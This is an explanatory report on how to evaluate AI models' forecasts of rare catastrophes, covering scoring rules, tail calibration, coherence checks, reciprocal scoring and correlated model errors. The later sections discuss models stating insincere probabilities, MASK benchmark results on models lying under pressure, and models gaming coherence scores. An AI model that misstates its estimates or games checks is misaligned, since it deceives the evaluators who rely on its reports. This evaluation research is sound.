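Nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely could read the reports almost without error but had difficulty forecasting from them. Their average Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. In a pilot with ten people, the crowd's forecasts of quantities were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

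Researchers can also use a simulation to score conditional forecasts, which AIRO collects but nobody can check in the real world. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and ran the altered game forward. Telling the nine models about the change brought their forecasts closer to the new outcome on average, but the gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a separate test with the republic, Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%.

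For rare events, the most useful option is to rerun the same simulated world many times with different random numbers, and compare the forecast with the event's frequency instead of a single outcome. Lee and colleagues propose this but have not yet tried it. If a civilization collapses in 10 of 10,000 runs, the true probability is about 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The language model only has to forecast once. A simple epidemic model would take much less computation to run 10,000 times than a strategy game.

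Freeciv has fixed rules and opponents that follow scripts, so whether skill in the game carries over to real wars is a separate question.

### Forecasts of quantities

A yes-or-no question about whether an epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people records only whether deaths passed that threshold. Asking how many people it will kill lets the forecast be scored against the actual number of deaths. Forecasters usually answer with a set of quantiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is the number they think deaths have a 90% chance of falling below.

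If q is the stated quantile, τ its level (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and y the outcome, the standard score is the pinball loss:

τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

Suppose a model gives 10,000 deaths as its 90th percentile. If 30,000 people die, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 20,000 = 18,000. If 1,000 die, it is 0.1 × 9,000 = 900. For a stated quantile q at level τ (here 0.9), the expected loss has slope F(q) − τ, where F(q) is the probability that the outcome is at most q. The expected loss is smallest when F(q) = τ, so a forecaster does best by stating the quantile it believes.

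The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. If F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, over all values of z

where 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The square is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most z?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. It also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels τ. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single value it is the absolute error.

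The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, which matters for quantities that can grow exponentially. If 1,000 people fall ill, a forecast of 100 scores 900 and a forecast of 10,000 scores 9,000, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. An evaluator who wants to score these two errors equally can compute the CRPS on the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome.

If the forecasts are calibrated, about 90% of outcomes should fall below the stated 90th percentiles, and 99% intervals should contain the outcome 99% of the time. The share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals is called their coverage.

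Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, measured coverage with a benchmark called FermiEval. Its questions ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answers are powers of ten. Small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 99% intervals that contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level hardly changed its coverage, which was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. When Epstein and colleagues built the intervals from the same model's token probabilities, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%, so its stated intervals left out some of the uncertainty in those probabilities.

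They also corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which measures how far answers fall outside the intervals on one set of questions and widens the intervals on another set accordingly. This brought coverage close to the target. The correction works only if the two sets are alike, and it needs more data for rarer outcomes. A corrected 99.9% interval requires at least 999 questions with known answers, and a 99.99% interval requires at least 9,999.

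### Capable models and broken trends

A model that is better at most tasks could still be worse at forecasting extremes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compares up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on series whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. The models gave five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. For each kind of data, the paper reports the rank correlation between a model's place on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its average CRPS. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models forecast better.

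| Data | Nearest horizon | Longer horizons | 95% interval for longer horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv, six quantities | +0.67 | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–62 | +0.64 | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |
| Simulated epidemics | – | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Simulated linear growth with a drop | – | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | – | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
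| House prices, 19 US cities | – | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | – | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |

The Freeciv horizons are 30 and 210 turns, and the measles horizons are 2 and 16 weeks. The measles correlation was −0.41 at 20 weeks.

In the simulated epidemics, infections grow exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission, and the models saw only the first 60 days. The control series grow linearly before a similar drop. More capable models did worse on the epidemics but better on the control series, and they still did better on linear series when the drop was permanent (+0.70). A sudden fall is therefore not enough to produce the effect, which seems to require accelerating growth as well. Influenza, whose seasons rise less steeply, showed no clear effect in either direction (+0.14, p = 0.50).

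The measles data are the most persuasive of the real series. Merrill and colleagues picked the house prices, hyperinflations and COVID-19 outbreaks because they knew the trend had broken. For measles, they used every pre-vaccine season with enough data, 1,339 series in all, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. But each series runs past the seasonal peak, so a forecaster who extended the growth for 16 weeks was bound to do badly.

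The worst errors were in the 90th percentile estimates. On the four Freeciv quantities that often fall, such as territory and treasury, the correlation between capability and the pinball loss for this percentile went from +0.78 at the nearest horizon to −0.57 at the furthest. For measles it went from +0.63 to −0.44. The scores for the 10th percentile changed much less. More capable models raised their upper estimates to follow the growth, and those estimates were far too high when it stopped.

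Averaged over the models, only 61% of the outcomes for those four Freeciv quantities and 21% of the measles outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile, so the upper estimates were usually too low. This coverage was better for more capable models, with correlations of +0.53 and +0.54, so they were better calibrated at the 90th percentile by the frequency standard that defines calibration. Their CRPS was worse because they sometimes overshot by enormous amounts. An evaluator who mainly fears understated risks might reasonably prefer them.

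More capable models also do better on the Brier score. On Freeciv's yes-or-no questions, the correlation with capability was +0.45. To rule out an effect of the question format, Merrill and colleagues used the quantile forecasts for the four quantities that often fall to derive the probability of exceeding the median outcome. The correlation was +0.50 for the Brier score of these probabilities and −0.51 for the CRPS of the same forecasts. For measles, the Brier score correlation was positive at every threshold from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. Since the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, much of the more capable models' worse CRPS probably comes from severities that fewer than a tenth of the outcomes reached, which a benchmark that uses one ordinary threshold would miss.

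### How far the finding goes

Models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1. At each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, they tested a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. Each model continued the same 100 epidemics and 100 linear series. The table gives the average CRPS 210 days ahead, leaving out the most extreme series.

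| Series | 70B base | 70B instruct | 405B base | 405B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Linear growth | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Increasing model size and training further each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and doing both made them far worse. Further training raised the CRPS at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

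An error of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ is absurd, since the largest simulated population was one million, but the prompt was only a row of numbers, with no indication that they counted people. The main reason for caution about these results is that most of the other series were also unlabelled, whereas a forecaster asked about a real epidemic would know that it was one.

Naming the subject had mixed effects. The correlation for COVID-19 changed from −0.49 to +0.39 when the prompt gave the country and starting date. The correlation for house prices rose above zero, and the effect shrank for measles and the simulated epidemics. Nothing changed for hyperinflation, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the 12 episodes. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation, but then gave a median forecast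 about seven million times too high.

The time-series runs also used the lowest available reasoning effort, but that probably doesn't explain the result. The Freeciv runs used each model's default setting, and among the 11 models that reasoned by default, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56 (p = 0.07). Using extended reasoning for three of the strongest models changed the long-range measles correlation by less than 0.03.

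All the models tested are older than the four that AIRO used at its launch, so the test needs repeating on current models, with labelled data and normal reasoning effort. The new test should also include forecasts of rarer outcomes, because the stated quantiles in this study end at the 90th percentile and it therefore has no direct forecasts of anything rarer than one in ten.

### Check the tail separately

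Testing calibration further into the tail requires making good use of the few large outcomes. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) first check how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t, and then how far they exceed it.

The first check is the observed-to-expected ratio for the question "Will the outcome exceed t?". The second uses only the outcomes that did. For each one, the evaluator calculates

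z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

For each outcome y above the threshold t, z is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome no larger than y, given that the outcome exceeded t. If the forecasts are calibrated, the z values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, outcomes beyond the threshold are larger than the forecasts imply.

In an invented example, a model makes 500 forecasts of yearly epidemic deaths in different countries. Each gives a 4% chance of more than 1,000 deaths and a 0.4% chance of more than 10,000. The forecasts imply 20 epidemics above 1,000 deaths, and 22 happen, so the first check shows no problem. An outcome of exactly 10,000 has z = (0.996 − 0.96)/0.04 = 0.9, so about two of the 22 should exceed 10,000. If seven do, that is good evidence that the model understates the risk of severe epidemics, because seven or more would occur only 0.4% of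 the time if the model were calibrated and the outcomes were independent.

Neither check is enough alone. A model that gives large epidemics of every severity a tenth of their true probability still gets evenly spread z values. The model in the example is right about how often epidemics pass the threshold but wrong about how severe those epidemics are.

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They compared two statistical corrections of the same weather model. The one based on a logistic distribution had a CRPS about 1% better, but its tail was too thin and it failed both checks at 10 and 15 mm of rain. The other used a distribution designed for extremes and did far better on the checks, though it still had low p-values of 0.01 for severity at 10 mm and 0.04 for frequency at 15 mm. These tests treat neighbouring stations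 as independent, which exaggerates the evidence against every method.

More flexible models can still be miscalibrated in the tail. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of model for British wind speeds, two of them based on neural networks. All three were miscalibrated above 12.5 metres per second, a speed that about 2.5% of observations exceeded. Adding a penalty for tail errors during training improved the forecasts of strong winds but worsened those of ordinary winds. They also tried a version of the CRPS that gives extra weight to thresholds above a chosen value. This version is still a proper score, so it avoids the problem of scoring only the disasters that happened.

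### Extrapolate beyond the record

Extreme value theory goes one step further and estimates the probability of outcomes larger than any in the record. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y > u + x, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess. The shape γ determines how quickly larger outcomes become rarer. If γ is negative, there is a largest possible outcome. As γ approaches 0, the probabilities fall exponentially. If γ is positive, they fall much more slowly, as a power of the size.

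Suppose a record contains 100 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and the estimates are σ = 1,000 and γ = 1. The standard error of γ is then about (1 + γ)/√100, or 0.2, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. In the next table, σ stays fixed and only γ changes.

| Shape γ | Chance that an epidemic above 1,000 deaths exceeds 10,000 | Chance that it exceeds 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.5% | 1 in 43,000 |
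| 0.8 | 7.2% | 1 in 4,300 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 12.8% | 1 in 370 |
| 1.4 | 15.5% | 1 in 180 |

The answers differ by a factor of about three at 10,000 deaths and about 240 at one million, although all five shapes are compatible with the same 100 epidemics. Halving the standard error would take 400 epidemics. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with water levels. Two distributions with shapes of 1 and 1.1 have the same median of one metre, but the levels with a 1% chance of being exceeded are 99 and 138 metres respectively.

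An evaluator can use the same theory to test a language model's extrapolation. Far above the threshold, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic 10^(1/γ) times rarer. If a model's stated probabilities fall a hundredfold with each tenfold increase, they imply a shape of γ = 0.5. That is just outside the interval in the example, so the model is probably understating the probability of the largest epidemics. The evaluator can learn this even if the data include no epidemic with a million deaths.

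The conclusion depends on large epidemics following the same pattern as smaller ones. The formula does not account for the size of the world's population or for a new cause, such as an engineered virus. The choice of the threshold u also matters, because a low u includes ordinary outcomes that may follow a different pattern, and a high u leaves few data. When γ is 1 or more, the distribution's mean is infinite, so the average CRPS in deaths does not converge as the test includes more epidemics. Scoring the logarithm of deaths avoids this problem.

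### Why no score can certify the tail

No proper score exists for the shape itself, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. Two distributions, one with shape 0.5 and one with shape 1, illustrate their argument. If outcomes come from the second with probability λ and otherwise from the first, the mixture has shape 1 for any λ above 0, because the heavier tail dominates far enough out.

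Suppose a score always gave the best expected value to a report of the true shape. At λ = 0, reporting 0.5 would then have to beat reporting 1 by some margin. The expected difference between the two reports changes linearly with λ, so for a small enough positive λ, 0.5 still has the better expected score. But the true shape is then 1, which contradicts the assumption.

Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem, because for any proper score, some forecasts with the wrong tail have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues extend the result to evaluations that combine several scores.

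Even a moderate error in the tail may barely affect an average score. In a simulation with a million outcomes, Taillardat and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster with one whose forecasts had the right form but a scale 10% too large. The second forecaster's average CRPS was only 0.48% worse, but it would give a probability of 0.023% to an outcome that the ideal forecaster would give 0.01%.

The impossibility result concerns the limit, infinitely far out in the tail, so tests at a fixed severity threshold still work. For the question "Will more than 10,000 people die?", the true probability still gets the best logarithmic score on average, and enough outcomes will show that a wrong probability is wrong. It's also still possible to estimate the tail's shape by assuming a particular family of distributions, as in the epidemic example, but any conclusions beyond the data then depend on that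 assumption.

An evaluator should therefore set several severity thresholds in advance, keeping to levels that enough outcomes are likely to exceed. At each threshold, the evaluator should check the model's predictions of how often outcomes exceed it and by how much. For larger severities, reporting the range of probabilities allowed by plausible shapes of the distribution's tail is more honest than saying the model passed or failed.

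## Check coherence when no outcome will arrive

An evaluator can check whether a model's forecasts for 2050 are coherent without waiting for the outcomes. A set of forecasts is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability.

Suppose a model gives a 1% probability of a coup in each of 1,000 country-years. In separate conversations, the evaluator asks for the probability of no coup, and the model answers 98% each time. These forecasts imply 10 country-years with a coup and 980 without, which add up to 990 instead of 1,000, so the two sets of forecasts cannot both be calibrated, whatever happens.

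A coherence test can expose bad forecasts but can't show that forecasts are good. If the model changes its second answer to 99%, the contradiction disappears, even though the true rate could still be 5%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent.

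### The checks

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Event and complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Longer horizon | P(A by 2030) ≤ P(A by 2050) |
| Lower threshold | P(over 1 million deaths) ≤ P(over 100,000 deaths) |
| Part and whole | P(AI-caused catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe from any cause) |
| Either of two events | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) |
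| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |

The total probability check suits AIRO's conditional forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and then the risk if the score turns out above or below its median forecast. By definition, the model gives the score a 50% probability of falling on each side of that median. If it forecasts a risk of 0.47% overall and 0.6% for scores above the median, it therefore has to forecast 0.34% for scores below the median to be coherent.

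The threshold check works only if one event contains the other. AIRO's thresholds for AI incidents count economic damage and illness as well as deaths, with $220 billion in damages equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The probability a model gives to 100,000 deaths alone should therefore be no higher than the probability it gives to an incident that meets the corresponding AIRO threshold.

For paraphrases, the evaluator should also run each wording several times. A difference between the model's answers to two wordings counts as incoherence only if it is larger than the usual difference between runs of the same wording.

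### What AIRO's figures imply for each year

The models made AIRO's launch forecasts on 10 September 2026, so the 12-month forecast ends in September 2027, about 3.3 years before the end of 2030. Dividing the probability added in each period by the period's length gives a yearly average.

| Period | AI-caused | Any cause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
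| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.28% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.08% |

(Strictly, the yearly risk should assume that no catastrophe has happened yet. This changes the figures only slightly, for example from 0.28% to 0.29%.)

AIRO's headline figures pass the horizon check and the part-and-whole check, but they imply that the yearly risk of an AI-caused catastrophe rises about fourteenfold after the first year. The rise could be anywhere from 9-fold to 28-fold, because the first-year figure, published as 0.01%, could have been anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding.

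A steep rise could be right, since AI capabilities are growing quickly. The figures up to 2030 would fit an annual risk that grows 2.8-fold each year and reaches about 0.3% in 2030. That growth would then have to stop almost at once, because the average for the next 20 years is 0.28%. A reviewer can ask each model what would change after 2027 and why the growth would end around 2030.

The last column shows the implied risk of a catastrophe from other causes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, if AI does not cause one. This risk rises sixfold after the first year and then halves. It is hard to see why wars and natural pandemics would follow that pattern. The models may have based their 12-month answers on the recent absence of catastrophes and their longer forecasts on published estimates, but the pattern could also come from the way AIRO combines the models.

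### Medians can contradict each other

AIRO publishes medians, which can be incoherent even if every model's probabilities are coherent. In this invented example, no catastrophe has two causes, so each model's first two probabilities add up to its third.

| | AI-caused | Other causes | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Model B | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| Model C | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 7% |

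The medians leave five percentage points of risk unattributed to any cause. Subtracting one AIRO median from another can produce the same kind of error, so the odd pattern for other causes may not appear in any single model's forecasts.

Some checks carry over to medians. If every model gives at least as high a probability for 2050 as for 2030, the medians will be in the same order. So if the medians fail this horizon check, at least one model is incoherent. Checks that involve sums or products need each model's own forecasts, which AIRO also reports. Using the mean instead of the median would keep sums coherent, but the mean conditional probability times the mean probability of the condition could still differ from the mean joint probability.

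### The arbitrage measure

Small contradictions are common, so an evaluator needs to measure their size. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) introduced a measure based on arbitrage. It treats the model's probabilities as the prices of bets and calculates the largest profit a trader could guarantee, whatever happens, by combining those bets. A combination that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

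Let p be the stated probability of an event and q the stated probability of its complement. With the logarithmic pricing rule that Paleka and colleagues use, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

V is zero when p and q add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01, roughly the value for answers of 50% and 60%. That threshold is too lenient for rare events.

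| Stated probability | Probability implied by the complement | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | Fails |
| 1% | 10% | 0.050 | Fails |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.0047 | Passes |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0005 | Passes |

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.01% in one answer and implies 0.1% in another, the two estimates differ by a factor of ten but by only 0.09 percentage points, so they easily pass a check based on the absolute difference. For small probabilities, the evaluator should compare the ratio of the two estimates with a limit set in advance. The answer format also has to allow enough decimals to express the probability that the event won't happen, such as 99.99%.

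### Whether coherent models are more accurate

Coherence would be more useful if it predicted accuracy. To test this, Paleka and colleagues took questions from forecasting platforms and generated others from news articles. They used a language model to write logically related questions, asked the forecasters each one separately, and compared how much each forecaster's answers contradicted one another with its Brier score. In the table, a positive correlation means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

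| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either of two events | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Checks on conditional probabilities were the best guide to forecasting accuracy, and several simpler checks were poor guides. Part of the correlation between coherence and accuracy arises because stronger models tend to be better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The models date from 2024, and o1-mini, one of the best at reasoning, failed the complement check on more than half the pairs.

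Later tests on newer models found stronger correlations. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a share's return on the next day would fall in various ranges, with 14 questions for each of 100 cases. Using a simpler version of the arbitrage measure, they found guaranteed profits ranging from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings on this measure and on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. The arbitrage measure showed a statistically clear difference between the models in 101 of the 105 pairs, compared with 32 for the Brier score. Because the test needs no outcomes, it could also be run on daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, where it gave profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents.

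FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* checks forecasts for contradictions of common sense as well as logic. Suppose a model gives an 8% probability that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and 7% that it will invade Austria. The numbers are logically coherent, but they imply that if Russia invades such a country, it will almost certainly be Austria. FutureSearch had a reviewing model find and repair such combinations, and measured how far the forecasts had to move. On 1,430 questions, the rank correlation between this measure and the accuracy of nine forecasting agents was 0.85. The repairs improved all nine Brier scores, four of them significantly, though by no more than about 0.003. But the reviewing model has to judge what is plausible, so the measure partly reflects how far an agent disagrees with another capable forecaster.

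The fourteenfold jump in AIRO's figures needs the same kind of review, since it breaks no law of probability. But these correlations come from questions of all kinds or from ordinary market movements, so they are weak evidence that coherence predicts accuracy for probabilities near zero.

### How a forecaster can pass without knowing anything

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the complement, paraphrase and total probability checks, as Paleka and colleagues note. A model can pass every check in the first table by assigning 0% to every catastrophe, under any condition, and 100% to the catastrophe not happening.

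Training a model to be coherent may have a similar result. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks itself related questions and adjusts its answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. It became more coherent on the checks used to adjust its answers, but not reliably on other checks, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. If developers train a model to improve its coherence score, the score may stop being a guide to accuracy. An evaluator can make it harder to train for the score by keeping the related questions secret and using different kinds of checks each time.

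Measured coherence also depends on how the questions are asked. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its incoherence almost vanished, because the model could make the answers fit together. The evaluator should therefore use a separate conversation for each question, unless the live system asks them together. Incoherence rose significantly when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and much more when the user offered a gut feeling of 70%. Averaging five runs hardly reduced incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical every time.

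### Questions about success and failure

Complementary questions can also show whether a model's contradictions lean in one direction. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 scenarios about everyday matters such as exams, business projects and health. They asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure, both as whole numbers from 0 to 100. Their score is

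Skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

Fourteen models had a positive skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic, ranging from +4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative skew. When a scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its average answer by 3.6 points, about a third of its 10-point skew.

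The label is doubtful, however, because the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats success and failure alike. A model has a skew of +10 whether it answers 60 for success and 50 for failure or the reverse. A positive skew therefore means that the model gives a higher probability to whichever outcome it is asked about, not that it expects good outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama also look at the average answers for success and failure separately, but the scenarios have no known true probabilities, so a high average for success could be correct.

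The benchmark is still good evidence that further training changes how models answer such questions. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their chat-trained versions. Chat training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9. The direction of the change therefore depends on the developer's training methods, and an evaluator can't assume a new model will behave like another company's.

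A positive skew would make a catastrophe look more likely when the question is "Will it happen?" than when it is "Will the world avoid it?" The scenarios in OptimismBench have reasonable answers between 20% and 80%, so the size of the skew at 0.01% is unknown. An evaluator should ask both questions about each catastrophe and publish both answers.

### Reciprocal scoring

Coherence checks give a forecaster no reason to research a question. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a reward that gives forecasters a reason, even if the question will never resolve. They divide skilled forecasters into two independent groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If the other group is skilled, unbiased and hard-working, a forecaster's best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

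The method can reward forecasters who do no research. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They can win by researching the question and all answering 500 million, but they can also win by all answering zero. Karger and colleagues show that answering zero without research fails if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research anyway and expects careful research to lead others to the same number.

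They tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered $100 prizes. One group competed on accuracy, another competed on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the control group's winners were drawn at random. The scores below are median errors in standard deviations, relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

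| Group | Central forecast | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Both rewards led to clearly better forecasts than the control group's. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the central forecasts (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on all forecasts from the 5th to the 95th percentile (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weaker evidence about how it would work for catastrophes, because the panel could look up recent data on all ten subjects and its members had a track record on similar questions.

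Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for existential risks and other long-range questions. They suggest a prize based on squared distance, which barely distinguishes 0.01% from 1%. For small probabilities, the evaluator would need a different measure, such as squared distance between log-odds.

A bigger difficulty is that reciprocal scoring penalizes justified dissent. A forecaster who finds a danger that the other group has overlooked has an incentive to leave it out, because including it would move their answer away from the median. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will rarely miss anything important. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But copies of one language model do not have independent chances of finding it,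 and different models may not either.

### When models agree for bad reasons

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts the idea to language models by rewarding an answer for helping a judge model predict the other models' answers. A true answer can help the judge, but so can a mistake that all the models learned from the same text.

Models often make the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to a chemistry problem because they all reported the energy per mole when the question required it per gram. Models could just as easily share a convention about catastrophes, such as which reference class to start from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Using models from several companies may not help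 much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

The correlation is harder to measure for forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. At face value, the three models would be equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. But Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcome, which raises the correlation. For rare events, this effect dominates the measured correlation. If two forecasters each flipped a coin to choose between 0.5% and 1.5% for events with a true probability of 1%, their errors would have a correlation above 0.99.

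Measuring what each model adds to a group is more informative. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. Always answering 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. Excluding Grok 4, whose forecasts differed most from those of the other off-the-shelf models, lowered the best possible score by about 1.7 points. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable. The sample is small and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the order of the models is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

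Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which combining 15 small models left their bias on estimation problems unchanged. Independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four.

AIRO's four launch models came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also search the web, where they can find the expert panel's published forecasts and earlier AIRO results. If their answers moved closer to the experts' 2% for 2050, the evaluator would need to know whether they had found new evidence or copied the figure. The evaluator could check by blocking pages that contain published risk estimates, asking again, and seeing whether the models still agree.

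## Test whether the stated probability is sincere

All the tests so far assume that the probability a model states is its actual estimate. But a model that copied the experts' 2% for 2050 might give advice or make choices that fit a very different risk. A stated probability is sincere if it matches the estimate that guides the model's other answers and decisions. Sincerity is separate from accuracy, because a model can sincerely state a wrong probability or happen to state the right one while relying on another.

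| | The model's own estimate is 2% | The model's own estimate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| It states its estimate | 2%: sincere and right | 0.1%: sincere but wrong |
| It states another number | 0.1%: insincere and wrong | 2%: insincere but right |

Outcome scores depend only on the stated number, so the two models that state 0.1% get identical scores. A test with 300 independent questions has a 98% chance of producing two or more events. If it does, the evaluator would reject the 0.1% estimate without learning which fault caused it. The insincere model that states 2% would pass.

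The cause of the error affects what the evaluator can do about it. A calibration regression can correct the estimates of a model that sincerely underestimates all rare events. But if the model understates only the dangers of AI, the evaluator can't detect this from its record on coups and banking crises.

### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately for statements of fact. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and they count the belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the known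 answer.

Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but not more honest.

These models are now old, but the design is still useful. An evaluator who applies it to probabilities has to allow for ordinary variation, since a model that answers 0.1% and then 0.12% has not lied. A more serious limitation is that MASK defines belief as the answer a model gives without pressure, so a model that understated a risk in every setting would count as honest.

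### What "the model's own estimate" can mean

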